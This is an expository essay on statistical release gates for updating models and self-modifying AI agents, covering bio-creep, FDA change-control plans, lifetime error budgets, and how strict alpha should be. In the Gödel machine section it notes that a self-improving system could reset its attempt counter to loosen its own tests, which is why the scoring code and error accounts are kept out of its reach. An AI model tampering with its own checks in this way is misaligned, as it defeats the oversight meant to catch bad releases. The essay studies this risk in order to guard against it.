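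Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* warns that standard sequential tests can have too high an error rate when a team measures the same users repeatedly. A metric such as total listening time keeps growing for each user during the test, so new data are not independent of old data. A team can avoid this problem by measuring each user over a fixed window, such as their first seven days, and counting only users who have completed it.

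The usual analysis also assumes that the version one user gets doesn't affect other users. Suppose a ride-hailing company offers drivers a bonus in half of a city's zones. If rides rise by 5% there only because drivers leave the other zones, where rides fall by 5%, the A/B test shows a difference of about 10%. Offering the bonus everywhere might add no rides. This kind of interference can also hide harm. If the chatbot's candidate sends more customers to human staff, everyone waits longer, including customers who used the incumbent, so the difference between the two groups doesn't include the extra wait.

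Adding more users won't correct these errors. The company can instead randomize larger units that affect one another less, such as whole cities, or switch an entire city between the two versions at random times. Both options reduce power because they leave fewer independent units. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) instead adjusts the estimate when choosing which zones should receive driver incentives. For each incentive plan, it subtracts the largest error that interference could cause, as well as the allowance for noise. A plan passes only if the resulting lower bound still meets the guardrail.

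## What happens over a long series of releases?

A candidate that passes its tests becomes the new incumbent, and the team starts work on the next one. Small errors can add up over months or years. As in a search over many candidates, each test brings another chance of a false release. A team that tests one useless candidate a month at α = 5% has a 46% chance of at least one false release in a year and a 95% chance in five years.

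Losses can build up under a tolerance even if every test result is correct. Suppose the chatbot company accepts a drop of up to 1 percentage point, and each new version is truly 0.8 points worse than the one before, perhaps because engineers keep making the model cheaper to run. Every version meets the requirement, but each release lowers the reference point for the next. After ten releases, the chatbot is 8 points worse than at the start.

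This drift can do far more damage than occasional false releases. With a tolerance of zero and a standard error of one point, a candidate that is truly 1 point worse passes 0.4% of the time. The expected loss from one test (the size of the loss times the chance of passing) is at most about 0.008 points, whatever the candidate's true quality, so a year of monthly tests would lower quality by at most about 0.1 points on average. A 1-point tolerance removes this limit, and larger tests speed up the drift. A candidate that is 0.8 points worse passes 7% of the time with 1,000 questions and 64% of the time with 100,000, because the larger test correctly shows that the loss is within the tolerance.

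The company could allow a loss of only 0.1 points per release, so that ten releases could lose at most 1 point. But certifying a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent, with 90% power, would then take about 860,000 questions instead of 8,600. Comparing every candidate with both the incumbent and a fixed earlier version takes far fewer questions.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, show how certified gains add up for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays the same. If three releases have lower bounds of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3 points on their gains, the total gain is at least 1.4 points. The probability that this bound is wrong is at most the sum of the error levels of all the tests in the series, even if the tests are not independent. If the mix of user tasks changes between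 releases, the guaranteed gain shrinks by the total amount of change. The same addition explains the chatbot's decline, since ten lower bounds of −1 point guarantee only that the total loss is at most 10 points.

### Bio-creep

Statisticians noticed this kind of drift in drug trials and named it *bio-creep*. If each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the most recently approved one, the approved drugs can get gradually worse. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019, published in *Biometrics* in 2021), Feng, Emerson and Simon applied the idea to diagnostic software. They consider the risk greater for software than for drugs because companies can change software so easily. A company may also profit from changes that don't benefit patients, for example because competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps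 changing.

In the simulations, a company proposes a new model at each time step to predict whether a patient has a disease. The model's sensitivity is the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if it improves at least one of these measures and lowers neither by more than 5 percentage points.

This rule still allows bio-creep, even though it requires every loss to come with a gain. One update could lose 2.5 points of sensitivity and gain 1.25 points of specificity, and the next could lose 2.5 points of specificity and gain 1.25 points of sensitivity. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

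Feng and colleagues compared three choices of reference:

- Last version: test the candidate against the most recently approved model at α = 5%.
- First version: test it against the original model at α = 5%.
- All approved versions: require it to pass against every model approved so far, with an error budget for the series.

The third policy starts with the oldest approved model and stops at the first failure. As with slices, it doesn't need to divide the error level among the comparisons. Each comparison is a group-sequential test on data from new patients.

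The error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps to 0.2. An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model. Starting a test uses part of the budget, and the company gets that part back when the test leaves the window. If 15 tests shared the budget equally, each would have an error level of about 1.3%. With an endless window, the company would never get any budget back, and its tests would eventually have almost no power, a problem statisticians call *alpha-death*.

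A more generous version of the budget grows each time an approved model is shown to be better than the previous benchmark, with no tolerance allowed. Ordinary approvals don't increase it, because a company could keep getting them by alternating between two similar models.

The table shows three of the simulated scenarios, each repeated 50 times. In the slow decline, every proposal loses more on one measure than it gains on the other. In the rise and fall, proposals improve for 15 steps and then alternate between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. In the last scenario, the company retrains the same kind of model on a growing set of patient records. "Bad approvals" is the highest average number in any window.

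| Policy | Slow decline: bad approvals | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: average sensitivity | Retraining: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last version | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 79.1% | 84.0% |
| First version | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 76.6% | 84.5% |
| All approved, fixed budget | 0.00 | 77.8% | 0.00 | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| All approved, growing budget | 0.00 | 77.7% | 0.00 | 78.7% | 82.5% |
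| Approve everything | – | – | 15.00 | 76.2% | 92.2% |
| Never update | 0.00 | 78.8% | 0.00 | 69.7% | 57.4% |

In the slow decline, almost nine updates passed on average when each was compared with the last version, and sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%. Specificity fell by a similar amount. The other policies kept both measures within about 1 percentage point of the original model's.

Comparing with the first version worked there because the first model was good. In the rise-and-fall series, the first model had a sensitivity of only about 70%, so once later models had reached 80%, a candidate could be several points worse than the model in use and still beat the first model. The policy approved 43 models and did little better than approving everything.

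Comparing each candidate with the last version gave the best average result in the rise-and-fall series, 0.4 points above the policies with error budgets. Feng and colleagues attribute this to its higher error level, which allowed improvements to be approved sooner. This method also avoided most bad approvals, probably because both measures fell together during the declines, so worse candidates showed no gain on either. The choice of reference therefore matters most when candidates improve one measure but worsen another, or when a team regularly accepts small losses.

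With retraining, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of 95% or 96%, but approving everything got there much sooner than the more cautious policies did. Its average sensitivity over the run was almost 10 points higher than with the error-budget policies. There were few patient records at the start, so even a large early improvement was hard to prove. The gap was smaller when every proposal was 4 points better than the model in use. Approving everything then averaged 79.0%, compared with 77.1% for the last-version policy and about 75.5% for the two with error budgets.

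For most teams, a reasonable compromise is to require each candidate to be no worse than the incumbent by more than the tolerance, and also to stay close to the best version released so far. This stops the drift without using an outdated standard, but the team has to keep old versions working so it can run them on new test questions.

### When patients change

The error budgets assume that the patient population stays the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated changing populations, using candidates that were worse than the current model on average. When a candidate was worse at every point in time, the budget kept bad approvals rare even as the models' accuracy changed. But when a candidate was temporarily better, the policy approved it, and average sensitivity fell to 68.7%, compared with 71.2% if the company never updated the model. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking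 of models is reasonably stable before using such a policy.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) replaces the limit on bad approvals with a limit on average loss. Its method, learning-to-approve, considers many approval strategies, from very strict to very lenient, and gives more weight to those that have worked well on recent patients. It can combine several models in a weighted average, and it can abstain and leave the decision to a clinician, which adds a fixed amount to the loss.

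If abstaining counts as a loss of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.05, the expected average loss over the whole period is at most 0.25. In simulations, the method abstained more often when models frequently got worse and approved updates quickly when conditions were stable. The guarantee is useful because it doesn't depend on the company proposing good models, but it allows bad periods if good ones balance them. It also requires a known limit on how quickly conditions can change and a correctly labeled random sample of patients at every step, which many hospitals would find hard to provide.

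### Change control plans at the FDA

When Feng, Emerson and Simon wrote their paper, the FDA required developers to lock a medical algorithm before marketing it and to submit later changes for separate review. The agency had just proposed letting companies specify in advance which changes they expected to make and how they would check them. It issued final guidance on such plans in December 2024 and again in August 2025.

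Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company writes a plan that describes the changes it intends to make and how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and that assesses their effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the application to market the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one. A change can still require a new submission, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when it does (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

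The plan resembles a release gate because the company sets the acceptance criteria before it has a candidate. According to FDA Law Blog (2025), the company must also explain how it will obtain training and test data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver updates. The blog's lawyers expect many manufacturers' existing test protocols to cover only the performance criteria, so these manufacturers will have to add the rest from their development plans.

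How well a plan prevents bio-creep depends on which version its criteria use as the reference. If a plan allows each update to lose 1 point relative to the previous version, a series of permitted updates can bring performance well below what the FDA originally reviewed. A company can prevent this by also setting a minimum relative to the authorized version and raising it after each proven improvement.

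Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automatic policy can control errors forever and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts do a thorough review every couple of years and that the automatic policy handle updates in between. The review could use evidence that the automatic tests don't cover, such as how doctors have changed their behavior in response to the software.

### An error budget with no end date

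An AI system that proposes changes to itself can go through thousands of candidates, and the number may not be known in advance. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving mathematically that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely available for systems that learn from noisy data. The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues introduced in October 2025 and revised in September 2026, accepts statistical evidence of improvement instead.

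Each attempt follows the same steps:

1. The system proposes changes and can screen them on development data.
2. It picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It gives the attempt a number, k, and reserves an error level for it before seeing any results.
4. It tests both versions on fresh data and adopts the candidate only if the candidate passes.
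5. It records the attempt, even if the attempt failed or a crash interrupted it.

One option is to test the kth attempt at level α/[k(k+1)]. At α = 5%, the first attempt is tested at 2.5%, the second at 0.83%, the third at 0.42% and the tenth at 0.045%. Because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), all but the first and last terms cancel when the levels are added. The first k levels sum to αk/(k+1), so the total never exceeds α, however many attempts there are. Daedalus tested every round at the full α, so its total risk kept growing.

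The levels sum to α, so the chance of any false release over the system's lifetime is at most α. This holds even though earlier results influence later candidates. The system draws new test data after freezing each candidate, so earlier results can't make it more likely to pass by luck. The system needs new data for every attempt, but it doesn't have to account for every possible history of verdicts, which ease.ml/ci and REUSE must do when they reuse a test set.

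The attempt number must count failures as well as releases. If the system could reset its counter by restarting, it could test every candidate at 2.5%. Wu and colleagues therefore put the scoring code, the test data and the error accounts in a protected layer that the system cannot change, and their guarantee depends on that protection.

The certificate also covers only exactly what was tested. Suppose a system lowers its learning rate (how much each training example changes the model), trains a new model and shows that it is better. That result justifies using the new model, but it doesn't show that the lower learning rate produces better models in general, because another training run with different random choices could produce a worse one. To certify the training method, the team would have to run it many times and compare the results with those of the old method.

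### What the budget gains

The main experiment used a small problem for which Wu and colleagues could calculate the true effect of every change. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves by dividing each area into slices, and its score was the share of areas it estimated to within a set error. In each of 40 rounds, the system could propose a different number of slices. They ran the experiment 2,000 times at each of two accuracy requirements.

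| Rule | Runs with a false release, looser requirement | Final score | Comparisons per run | Final score, stricter requirement | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only (8 comparisons) | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 | 61.0% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test each time | none | 77.7% | 2,634 | 61.0% | 859 |
| Screening, then shrinking levels | none | 77.7% | 2,848 | 61.0% | 1,021 |
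| Reject everything | none | 47.2% | 0 | 33.3% | 0 |

At the looser requirement, the full procedure avoided the false releases that screening alone made in 76.5% of runs, but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons and raised the final score by less than 2 points. Testing every candidate at 5% did just as well with fewer comparisons. At the stricter requirement, screening alone made no false releases either, so the extra testing did not help. The experiment supports testing candidates on more than eight examples but gives no reason to prefer a lifetime budget to an ordinary test each time.

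The two methods did differ in a second experiment, which used made-up gains and losses. Over 40 rounds, testing each candidate at 5% led to a false release in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.2% under the lifetime budget. Almost all of the extra false releases were changes with no effect. Testing at 5% led to a harmful release in at most one run out of 2,000.

The lifetime budget also blocked useful changes. When the best available changes were large, it accepted an average of 5.0 improvements per run, compared with 5.4 for the 5% test. When the best available changes were small, it accepted 0.3 compared with 1.3, and its total gain was about a quarter of the 5% test's. The budget was a poor trade-off in these simulations because the errors it prevented were mostly harmless.

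*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) makes a similar case for controlling each decision separately. It applies the betting test at α = 5% to agents that rewrite their own instructions. The agents were small language models that solved school math and science problems, and each rule for accepting a change compared instructions on 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, agents that kept any higher-scoring change made 13 to 21 changes per run on math problems. On 120 other problems, 72% to 100% of these changes brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. With PACE, the agents made fewer than one change per run, and their accuracy stayed within about a point of where it started.

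In another test, ZayxShawn gave an agent a harmful instruction whose removal would raise accuracy by about 57 points. PACE found this improvement at every error level tried, while a method that controlled the share of false changes across the whole series missed it completely at the 1% level. When removing the instruction would raise accuracy by only 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them on average.

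These results show that even a simple test is much better than keeping every candidate that scores higher. They are weaker evidence about long series. PACE limits the chance of error for each candidate, so a thousand useless candidates could still produce up to 50 false changes on average. The agent also reuses the same 40 problems, and ZayxShawn does not prove that the tests stay valid when earlier results influence later proposals. A lifetime error budget with fresh data is safer if one false change could do lasting damage.

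### One release and one refusal

Wu and colleagues applied the procedure to an image classifier that recognizes 100 kinds of objects. In each round, the system made three copies of the current model and trained them further with different learning rates. It then chose the copy that did best on development data.

The first candidate beat its parent by 11.9 points in a test of 25,000 images. It alone was right on 3,941 images, and the parent alone was right on 954. The test had an error level of 2.5%, and the candidate passed easily. The system then trained the next three copies from the new model. The best of these scored 0.4 points higher on development data, but in its release test it alone was right on 401 images and the incumbent alone on 405, so the system kept the incumbent.

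A final check on 12,804 other images supported both decisions. The first release raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better than the model it would have replaced. An ordinary 5% test would have led to the same decisions. Two attempts can show that the procedure works in practice, but they are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

The two release tests took about a minute of computing time, compared with about four hours for training. They needed no new labeling, because both drew at random from a large pool of images that were already labeled. Drawing a new random sample for each test keeps the test valid for accuracy on that pool, even if some images come up again, but it doesn't certify accuracy on images from elsewhere. Testing would cost far more for a chatbot company that had to pay people to grade 25,000 new answers for every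 attempt.

### When improvements stop passing

As the error level shrinks with each attempt, improvements become harder to certify. Wu and colleagues calculated the power of their betting test for a modest gain, in which the candidate wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%, with at most 512 comparisons. Power was 28.7% at the 5% level, 4.6% at the tenth attempt's level, and 1.0% at the fortieth's.

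A better test would help, but even the best possible test with 512 comparisons would lose most of its power as the significance level shrinks. Its power would fall from 73% at the 5% level to 14.6% at the tenth attempt and 4.0% at the fortieth.

More data could. For the chatbot, with a true gain of 2 points and models that disagree on 10% of questions, the normal approximation gives these test sizes for 90% power:

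| Attempt | Error level | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test | 5% | 2,100 |
| 1st | 2.5% | 2,600 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 5,300 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 8,100 |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 10,900 |

The amount of evidence needed grows slowly with the number of attempts, as it does when a team divides α among many candidates. The thousandth attempt needs only about four times as many questions as the first, so alpha-death is mostly a problem for teams that can't make their tests larger.

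A harder problem is that improvements usually get smaller as a system gets better. At the tenth attempt, detecting a half-point gain takes about 85,000 questions, compared with 5,300 for a 2-point gain. Cai and colleagues likewise find that certifying progress can require more testing as an agent approaches the highest possible score.

Cai and colleagues also show that a badly designed gate can stop progress early. Their first rule requires enough improvement on tasks where the agent fails and limits the average change on tasks where it succeeds. It counts the whole permitted change as a possible loss. Suppose the limit is 5 points and the allowances for measurement error total 2 points. An agent that succeeds on 94% of tasks can gain at most 6 points by fixing every failure. But the rule would require a gain of more than 6.7 points (0.94 × 5 + 2), so no candidate could pass. Measuring each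 candidate's actual losses on the tasks where the agent already succeeds, instead of assuming the maximum, allows further improvements to pass.

Wu and colleagues prove that a system with a lifetime budget α must eventually stop accepting changes if the evidence from its tests has a fixed maximum strength. Suppose no test result is more than C times as likely for the real candidate as for one with no effect. A candidate with no effect passes attempt k with probability at most αₖ, the level for that attempt, so the real candidate passes with probability at most Cαₖ. The levels sum to at most α, so the expected number of acceptances is at most Cα, even if the system runs forever and every candidate is an improvement.

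For example, suppose every candidate wins 55% of comparisons and each test has only ten. The strongest possible result, ten wins, is about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) times as likely as it would be with no effect. The expected number of acceptances over the system's lifetime is then at most 0.13. With 512 comparisons, C is so large that the limit doesn't matter in practice, although acceptances must still stop at some point. A system can avoid the limit by making its tests larger over time, or by using a windowed budget and giving up the lifetime guarantee.

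### A gate that accepted nothing

SEA, which Sengupta described in July 2026, uses a lifetime budget as part of a larger system for AI agents. It leaves the language model unchanged and edits the instructions and tools around it. For each proposed edit, the gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and computes a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts an allowance in case the edit changes the kinds of situations the agent meets.

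The error levels are proportional to 1/[k log²(k+1)], which shrinks more slowly in the long run than 1/[k(k+1)]. At α = 5%, the hundredth attempt gets an error level of 0.0007% instead of 0.0005%. Sengupta notes that the constant in such a formula must be chosen carefully. An obvious version, α/[2k log²(k+1)], adds up to 1.69α over all attempts, so a system with a nominal 5% error budget would actually have a budget of about 8.5%.

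The gate also allows a tolerance when comparing an edit with the current version. If that tolerance is positive, a lifetime budget can't prevent bio-creep, because the rule doesn't count losses within the tolerance as errors. Preventing it would require also testing each edit against a fixed earlier version.

Sengupta tested SEA on 52 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, the agent solved 29 tasks with SEA's algorithms switched off and 34 with the full system. With GLM 5.2, the count rose from 24 to 28. But the full system did not include the gate for edits, because each round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the other parts combined. The experiment therefore did not test whether the gate works.

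In a separate run with only the gate switched on, the agent solved 36 tasks, the best result of all. The gate accepted no edits, so this run effectively repeated the version that had solved 29. Chance alone can apparently change the result by seven tasks, more than the gain from the full system. With so few tasks, a gate that requires strong evidence should reject a five-task improvement, but it could also keep rejecting good edits indefinitely.

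## How strict should a gate be?

Most teams use an α of 5% by convention. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) notes that experimenters rarely derive this figure from their actual costs. They could do so by calculating what a gate is worth per candidate:

V = q × P_good × G − (1 − q) × P_bad × k × L − C

Here q is the share of candidates that are good, G is the points a good candidate gains, and L is the points a bad one loses. P_good and P_bad are the chances that a good and a bad candidate pass, respectively. The stakes ratio k is the number of gained points needed to make up for one lost point, and C is the penalty for testing and waiting.

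Suppose 20% of the chatbot company's candidates gain 2 points and the other 80% lose 2. The company tests each candidate on about 1,000 paired questions, so the standard error is about one point. The gates in the table all use this test, so C is left out. The last row uses the α that maximizes V at each stakes ratio.

| Gate | Good released | Bad released | V, equal stakes | V, lost point costs 20× | V, lost point costs 100× |
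|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate above zero | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.355 | −0.34 | −3.25 |
| α = 20% | 87.7% | 0.22% | 0.347 | 0.279 | −0.01 |
| α = 5% | 63.9% | 0.013% | 0.255 | 0.251 | 0.234 |
| Best α | – | – | 0.365 (α = 36%) | 0.295 (α = 14%) | 0.239 (α = 7%) |

When a lost point matters as much as a gained point, the point estimate is the best of the three fixed rules, and the 5% gate gives up more than a quarter of the available value. The 20% gate becomes best once a lost point outweighs about 1.2 gained points, and the 5% gate once it outweighs about 28. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) likewise treats α as a way to minimize expected loss and points out that lowering α can increase that loss.

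The best gate also depends on how much the bad candidates lose. If they lose half a point instead of 2, they are harder to tell from good ones, and the point estimate releases 31% of them. The 20% gate is then the best of the three even when a lost point matters only as much as a gained one, and the 5% gate is best when a lost point matters 20 times as much. A team that uses this model should therefore estimate both its success rate and the spread of true gains from its earlier tests.

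A gate's strictness depends on its tolerance as well as on α. A gate releases a candidate if the estimated gain is at least zσ − ε, so when the standard error σ is one point, a gate with an α of 5% and a tolerance ε of 0.8 points has almost the same cut-off as one with an α of 20% and no tolerance. But with a very large test, only the first would release a candidate with a true loss of half a point.

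### Reversible and irreversible harm

The stakes ratio depends largely on how long harm lasts. Suppose a good release would serve customers for 50 weeks, while the company would notice a bad one and restore the old version after two weeks. A point lost to a bad release then counts a twenty-fifth as much as a point gained from a good one. The point-estimate rule yields 0.39 points per candidate, compared with 0.26 for the 5% gate.

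This argument for leniency holds only if the company notices the harm. A live test needs about 6,600 customers in each group to reliably detect a 2-point change, so a company with little traffic might keep a bad version running for months. Some harms also remain after a rollback. If a chatbot reveals a customer's medical history, restoring the old version doesn't make the information private again. In such cases k can be in the hundreds or more, and a small change in the chance of release matters more than a large change in power.

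Delays can also compound when a team builds each candidate on the current version, because each improvement the gate holds back delays the start of the next. In medical-software simulations by Feng and colleagues, approving every retrained model did better than cautious testing, but that result would reverse if the proposed models usually got worse.

### The economics of many small tests

*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studies how a company should divide a limited number of users among experiments. It analyzes 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's Bing, with an average of 19 million users each. The main metric was the share of search sessions that succeeded. The average measured change was close to zero, but the largest was an improvement of about 1.5%, 24 times the standard deviation.

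Distributions with extreme values this common have *fat tails*. According to the newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains. A small test can detect a very large gain, so when most of the value comes from such gains, a company should test more ideas with fewer users each. Azevedo and colleagues estimated that running 20% more experiments with the same total number of users would raise expected gains by 18.5%. They also found that a test with 1 to 5 million users would capture much of the value of one with 20 million.

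However, fat tails do not necessarily favor a lenient threshold. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, used the Bing estimates to calculate when a company should implement an idea. The company starts with the distribution of true gains in its past experiments and updates it with the new result. It should release the change if the mean of the updated distribution, called the *posterior mean*, is higher than the cost of implementation.

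In the Bing example, the best threshold is a one-sided p-value of 32% if implementation is free. The threshold falls to 0.85% if implementation costs the equivalent of a 0.01% gain in the metric, and to about 0.015% (an estimate 3.61 standard errors above zero) if it costs the equivalent of a 0.05% gain. Most Bing ideas have almost no effect, so a modest positive result is usually luck, while a very large one is much more likely to be real. An idea with a modest result is therefore likely to be worth less than even a small implementation cost.

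*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger case for a lenient gate. The Netflix researchers fitted normal distributions to the true effects in three of the company's experimentation programs. For one program, with 5 million users per test and no implementation cost, the best one-sided significance threshold was closer to 50% than to 5%. In some of their simulations, a 5% threshold lost nearly 80% of the possible returns.

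They also calculated that, to justify 5% in that program, losses would have to matter about 60 times as much as gains, or each release would have to require roughly a year's work by several engineers or data scientists. They consider that much work realistic for some ideas but not others.

Sudijono and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of true gains, the rule that maximizes expected returns is equivalent to a significance test at some α. If the true gains are normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the test has standard error σ, the company should release a candidate when

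D̂/σ > −μσ/τ².

The chatbot's candidates have a mean gain of −1.2 points and a standard deviation of 1.6. If the gains were normally distributed, the cut-off would be 0.47 standard errors, or an α of 32%. So if errors in either direction are equally harmful, a low success rate does not justify a 5% threshold.

The same model shows why small tests can be attractive. Suppose the company can grade answers to 4,000 questions a month and has plenty of candidates of this quality.

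| Questions per candidate | Candidates tested | Best α | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 41% | 0.19 points |
| 1,000 | 4 | 32% | 0.56 points |
| 250 | 16 | 17% | 0.90 points |
| 125 | 32 | 9% | 0.70 points |

Sixteen rough tests produce almost five times the gain of one precise test, but the best α becomes stricter as the tests get smaller. A company that ran many small tests and kept α at 41% would release too many changes that make results worse.

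The table also assumes that gains add up, as Azevedo and colleagues do. This is reasonable for separate changes to a website, but not for 16 retrained versions of one chatbot, because the company can use only one version at a time. Most of the benefit of testing many candidates would then disappear, unless the company could combine their improvements in a new version and test that.

### The case for strictness

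The lenient thresholds make sense only if a useless change does little harm, but engineers have to maintain that change and work around it when they build later features. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* reports a simulation of how much this matters, in which 70% of the changes had no effect and the rest were equally likely to be good or bad.

When shipping had no cost, the best rule was to ship whichever version was ahead once the expected loss was small, which shipped about half the changes. Once shipping a change cost about 2% of a typical real effect, the better rule was to ship only if the data were at least twice as likely under a real effect as under no effect, which shipped about 18% of the changes. At higher shipping costs, rules with a 5% error level did best.

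This result is compatible with the Netflix result. In the Netflix model, true gains are normally distributed, so relatively few ideas have almost no effect, whereas most ideas in the simulation have almost none. The Bing data resemble the simulation in this respect, which is why a small implementation cost changes the threshold so much for Bing.

Some experimenters recommend even stricter tests when few ideas succeed. In a comment on Convert's *Type I Error (False Positive)* page, Ron Kohavi, who ran experimentation programs at Microsoft and Airbnb, suggests lowering the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%. He also recommends repeating tests with borderline results and combining the data. In the chatbot example, a one-sided threshold of 0.5% would reduce power from 64% to 28%. That loss is hard to justify if the company only wants better releases on average. The stricter threshold makes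 more sense if the company will also use each result to decide what to build next, since a false success could lead engineers to spend months on the wrong work.

### How teams respond to the threshold

So far we have assumed a fixed share of good candidates, but that share can depend on the gate. Suppose an engineer can test a useless candidate with one day's work and would receive a bonus worth ten days' pay if it launched. Under the point-estimate rule, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing, so the engineer's expected bonus is five days' pay. It falls to two days' pay at α = 20% and half a day's pay at α = 5%. The 5% gate would discourage the engineer from running the test, because the expected bonus is less than the pay for a day's work.

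*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) analyzes a similar problem, in which people proposing a product choose whether to have it tested. Below a certain α, nobody with an ineffective product finds the test worthwhile, so there are no false positives. Lowering α further only discourages people with effective products. The best threshold is therefore never below that level, but may be close to it when false positives are very harmful, as in drug approval.

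A company can also change how it pays its engineers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, model an engineer who knows more than the company about a feature's quality. Giving the engineer a share of the feature's long-run value can still reward a bad gamble, because the company usually can't make the engineer pay for the full loss from a harmful feature. In their model, the best contract sometimes includes a bonus for each launch and sometimes consists of that bonus alone. The bonus has to be large enough to make worthwhile tests attractive, but not so large that weak ones become attractive too.

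*Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) describes a part of Amazon's site where teams had received credit for roughly the raw gain measured in each test. Noisy tests produce more large gains by luck, so this rewarded teams for running many small tests of unambitious ideas. In 2024, the group running that part of the site switched to posterior means, which discount noisy results more heavily. With the chatbot's distribution of candidates, an estimated gain of 2 points would count as 1.1 points if the standard error were 1 point, but only 0.05 if it were 2.

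Kessler compared the five months from September 2023 with the same months a year later. The number of tests fell by about 15%, and their standard errors fell by more than 30%. The spread of true effects on the main metric roughly doubled, which suggests that teams were trying more ambitious ideas. Launches fell by more than half, but the estimated value of testing rose by about 60%. Another part of Amazon that kept the old scoring showed no such changes. However, the group changed its launch criteria at the same time as its scoring, so Kessler can't separate the effects of the two changes. The estimate of the spread in the earlier period was also imprecise.

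These findings qualify the advice to run many small tests. Azevedo and colleagues and Sudijono and colleagues calculate the best plan for a given supply of ideas, but Kessler's model and data suggest that teams choose different ideas when the scoring changes. If AI agents can produce candidates with almost no effort, a gate that rewards luck will probably receive many more weak candidates. Kessler proves a version of this, in which teams credited with raw results run as many tests as they can and put almost no effort into ambitious ideas as the cost of testing approaches zero.

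### Trying a rule on past experiments

A company can estimate the effect of a new release rule from its old experiments. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, did this with 123 past A/B tests at Netflix. The obvious method, adding up the measured gains of the versions each rule would have launched, exaggerates the gains because of the winner's curse.

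Their method instead divides the users in each experiment into groups. It applies the rule to all but one group, measures the chosen version's gain in the group left out, and repeats this for every group. Luck in the groups used to choose the version then has no effect on its measured gain.

Under its existing rule, Netflix launched the version with the largest statistically significant gain on a *proxy metric*, a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term goal. The researchers had developed a better proxy, and one new rule chose the version with the largest gain on it, provided that the version's gain was significant on either the old or the new proxy. They estimated that this rule would have increased the total long-term gain by 33%, and Netflix adopted it.

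The p-values for this improvement were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the new rule would have failed a conventional significance test. Chou and colleagues recommended it anyway because the possible gain was large and the downsides of switching were modest. A lenient threshold makes sense in cases like this. Most of the improvement seems to come from measuring the right thing, since the study did not compare different values of α. The same method could compare them, but replaying old experiments can't show how teams would change their proposals under a new rule.

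### A gate with two settings

The question-answering gate in *AGO AI Quality Gate* has a default profile and a slightly stricter "decision-grade" profile. Consultants who use the gate often have only a few dozen to a few hundred test cases. The gate calculates the probability that the candidate's true pass rate is more than 3 percentage points below the incumbent's. The default profile promotes the candidate if this probability is below 50%, and the decision-grade profile does so if it is below 40%. Both profiles block the candidate at 80% or more and send anything in between to a person for review.

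The simulation compared both profiles with a point-estimate rule that allows a measured drop of up to 3 points. The simulated candidates were 5 points worse than the incumbent, equally good or 5 points better. Each setting had 1,000 trials, with 20 to 200 test cases per version. The table gives the range of results across test sizes.

| Rule | Worse candidates released | Equal candidates released | Better candidates released |
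|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 29.3–41.8% | 56.3–82.1% | 76.7–99.8% |
| AGO, default | 29.8–43.9% | 60.6–83.0% | 77.4–99.8% |
| AGO, decision-grade | 22.2–35.1% | 51.4–76.2% | 71.5–99.4% |

The default profile is no safer than using the point estimate, because the probability of a drop of more than 3 points is below 50% roughly when the estimated drop is less than 3 points. The decision-grade profile corresponds to a lower-bound test at an α of about 40%. It stops more bad candidates but still releases 22% of them, even with 200 cases.

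With 200 cases, a 5% gate with the same tolerance would release about 1% of the worse candidates and 83% of the better ones, according to the normal approximation. If one candidate in five were better and the rest worse, with equal stakes, this gate would gain 0.77 points per candidate. The decision-grade profile would gain 0.11, and the point estimate would lose 0.17. The stricter gate does better here even without extra weight on harm, partly because the 3-point tolerance makes the other rules so lenient.

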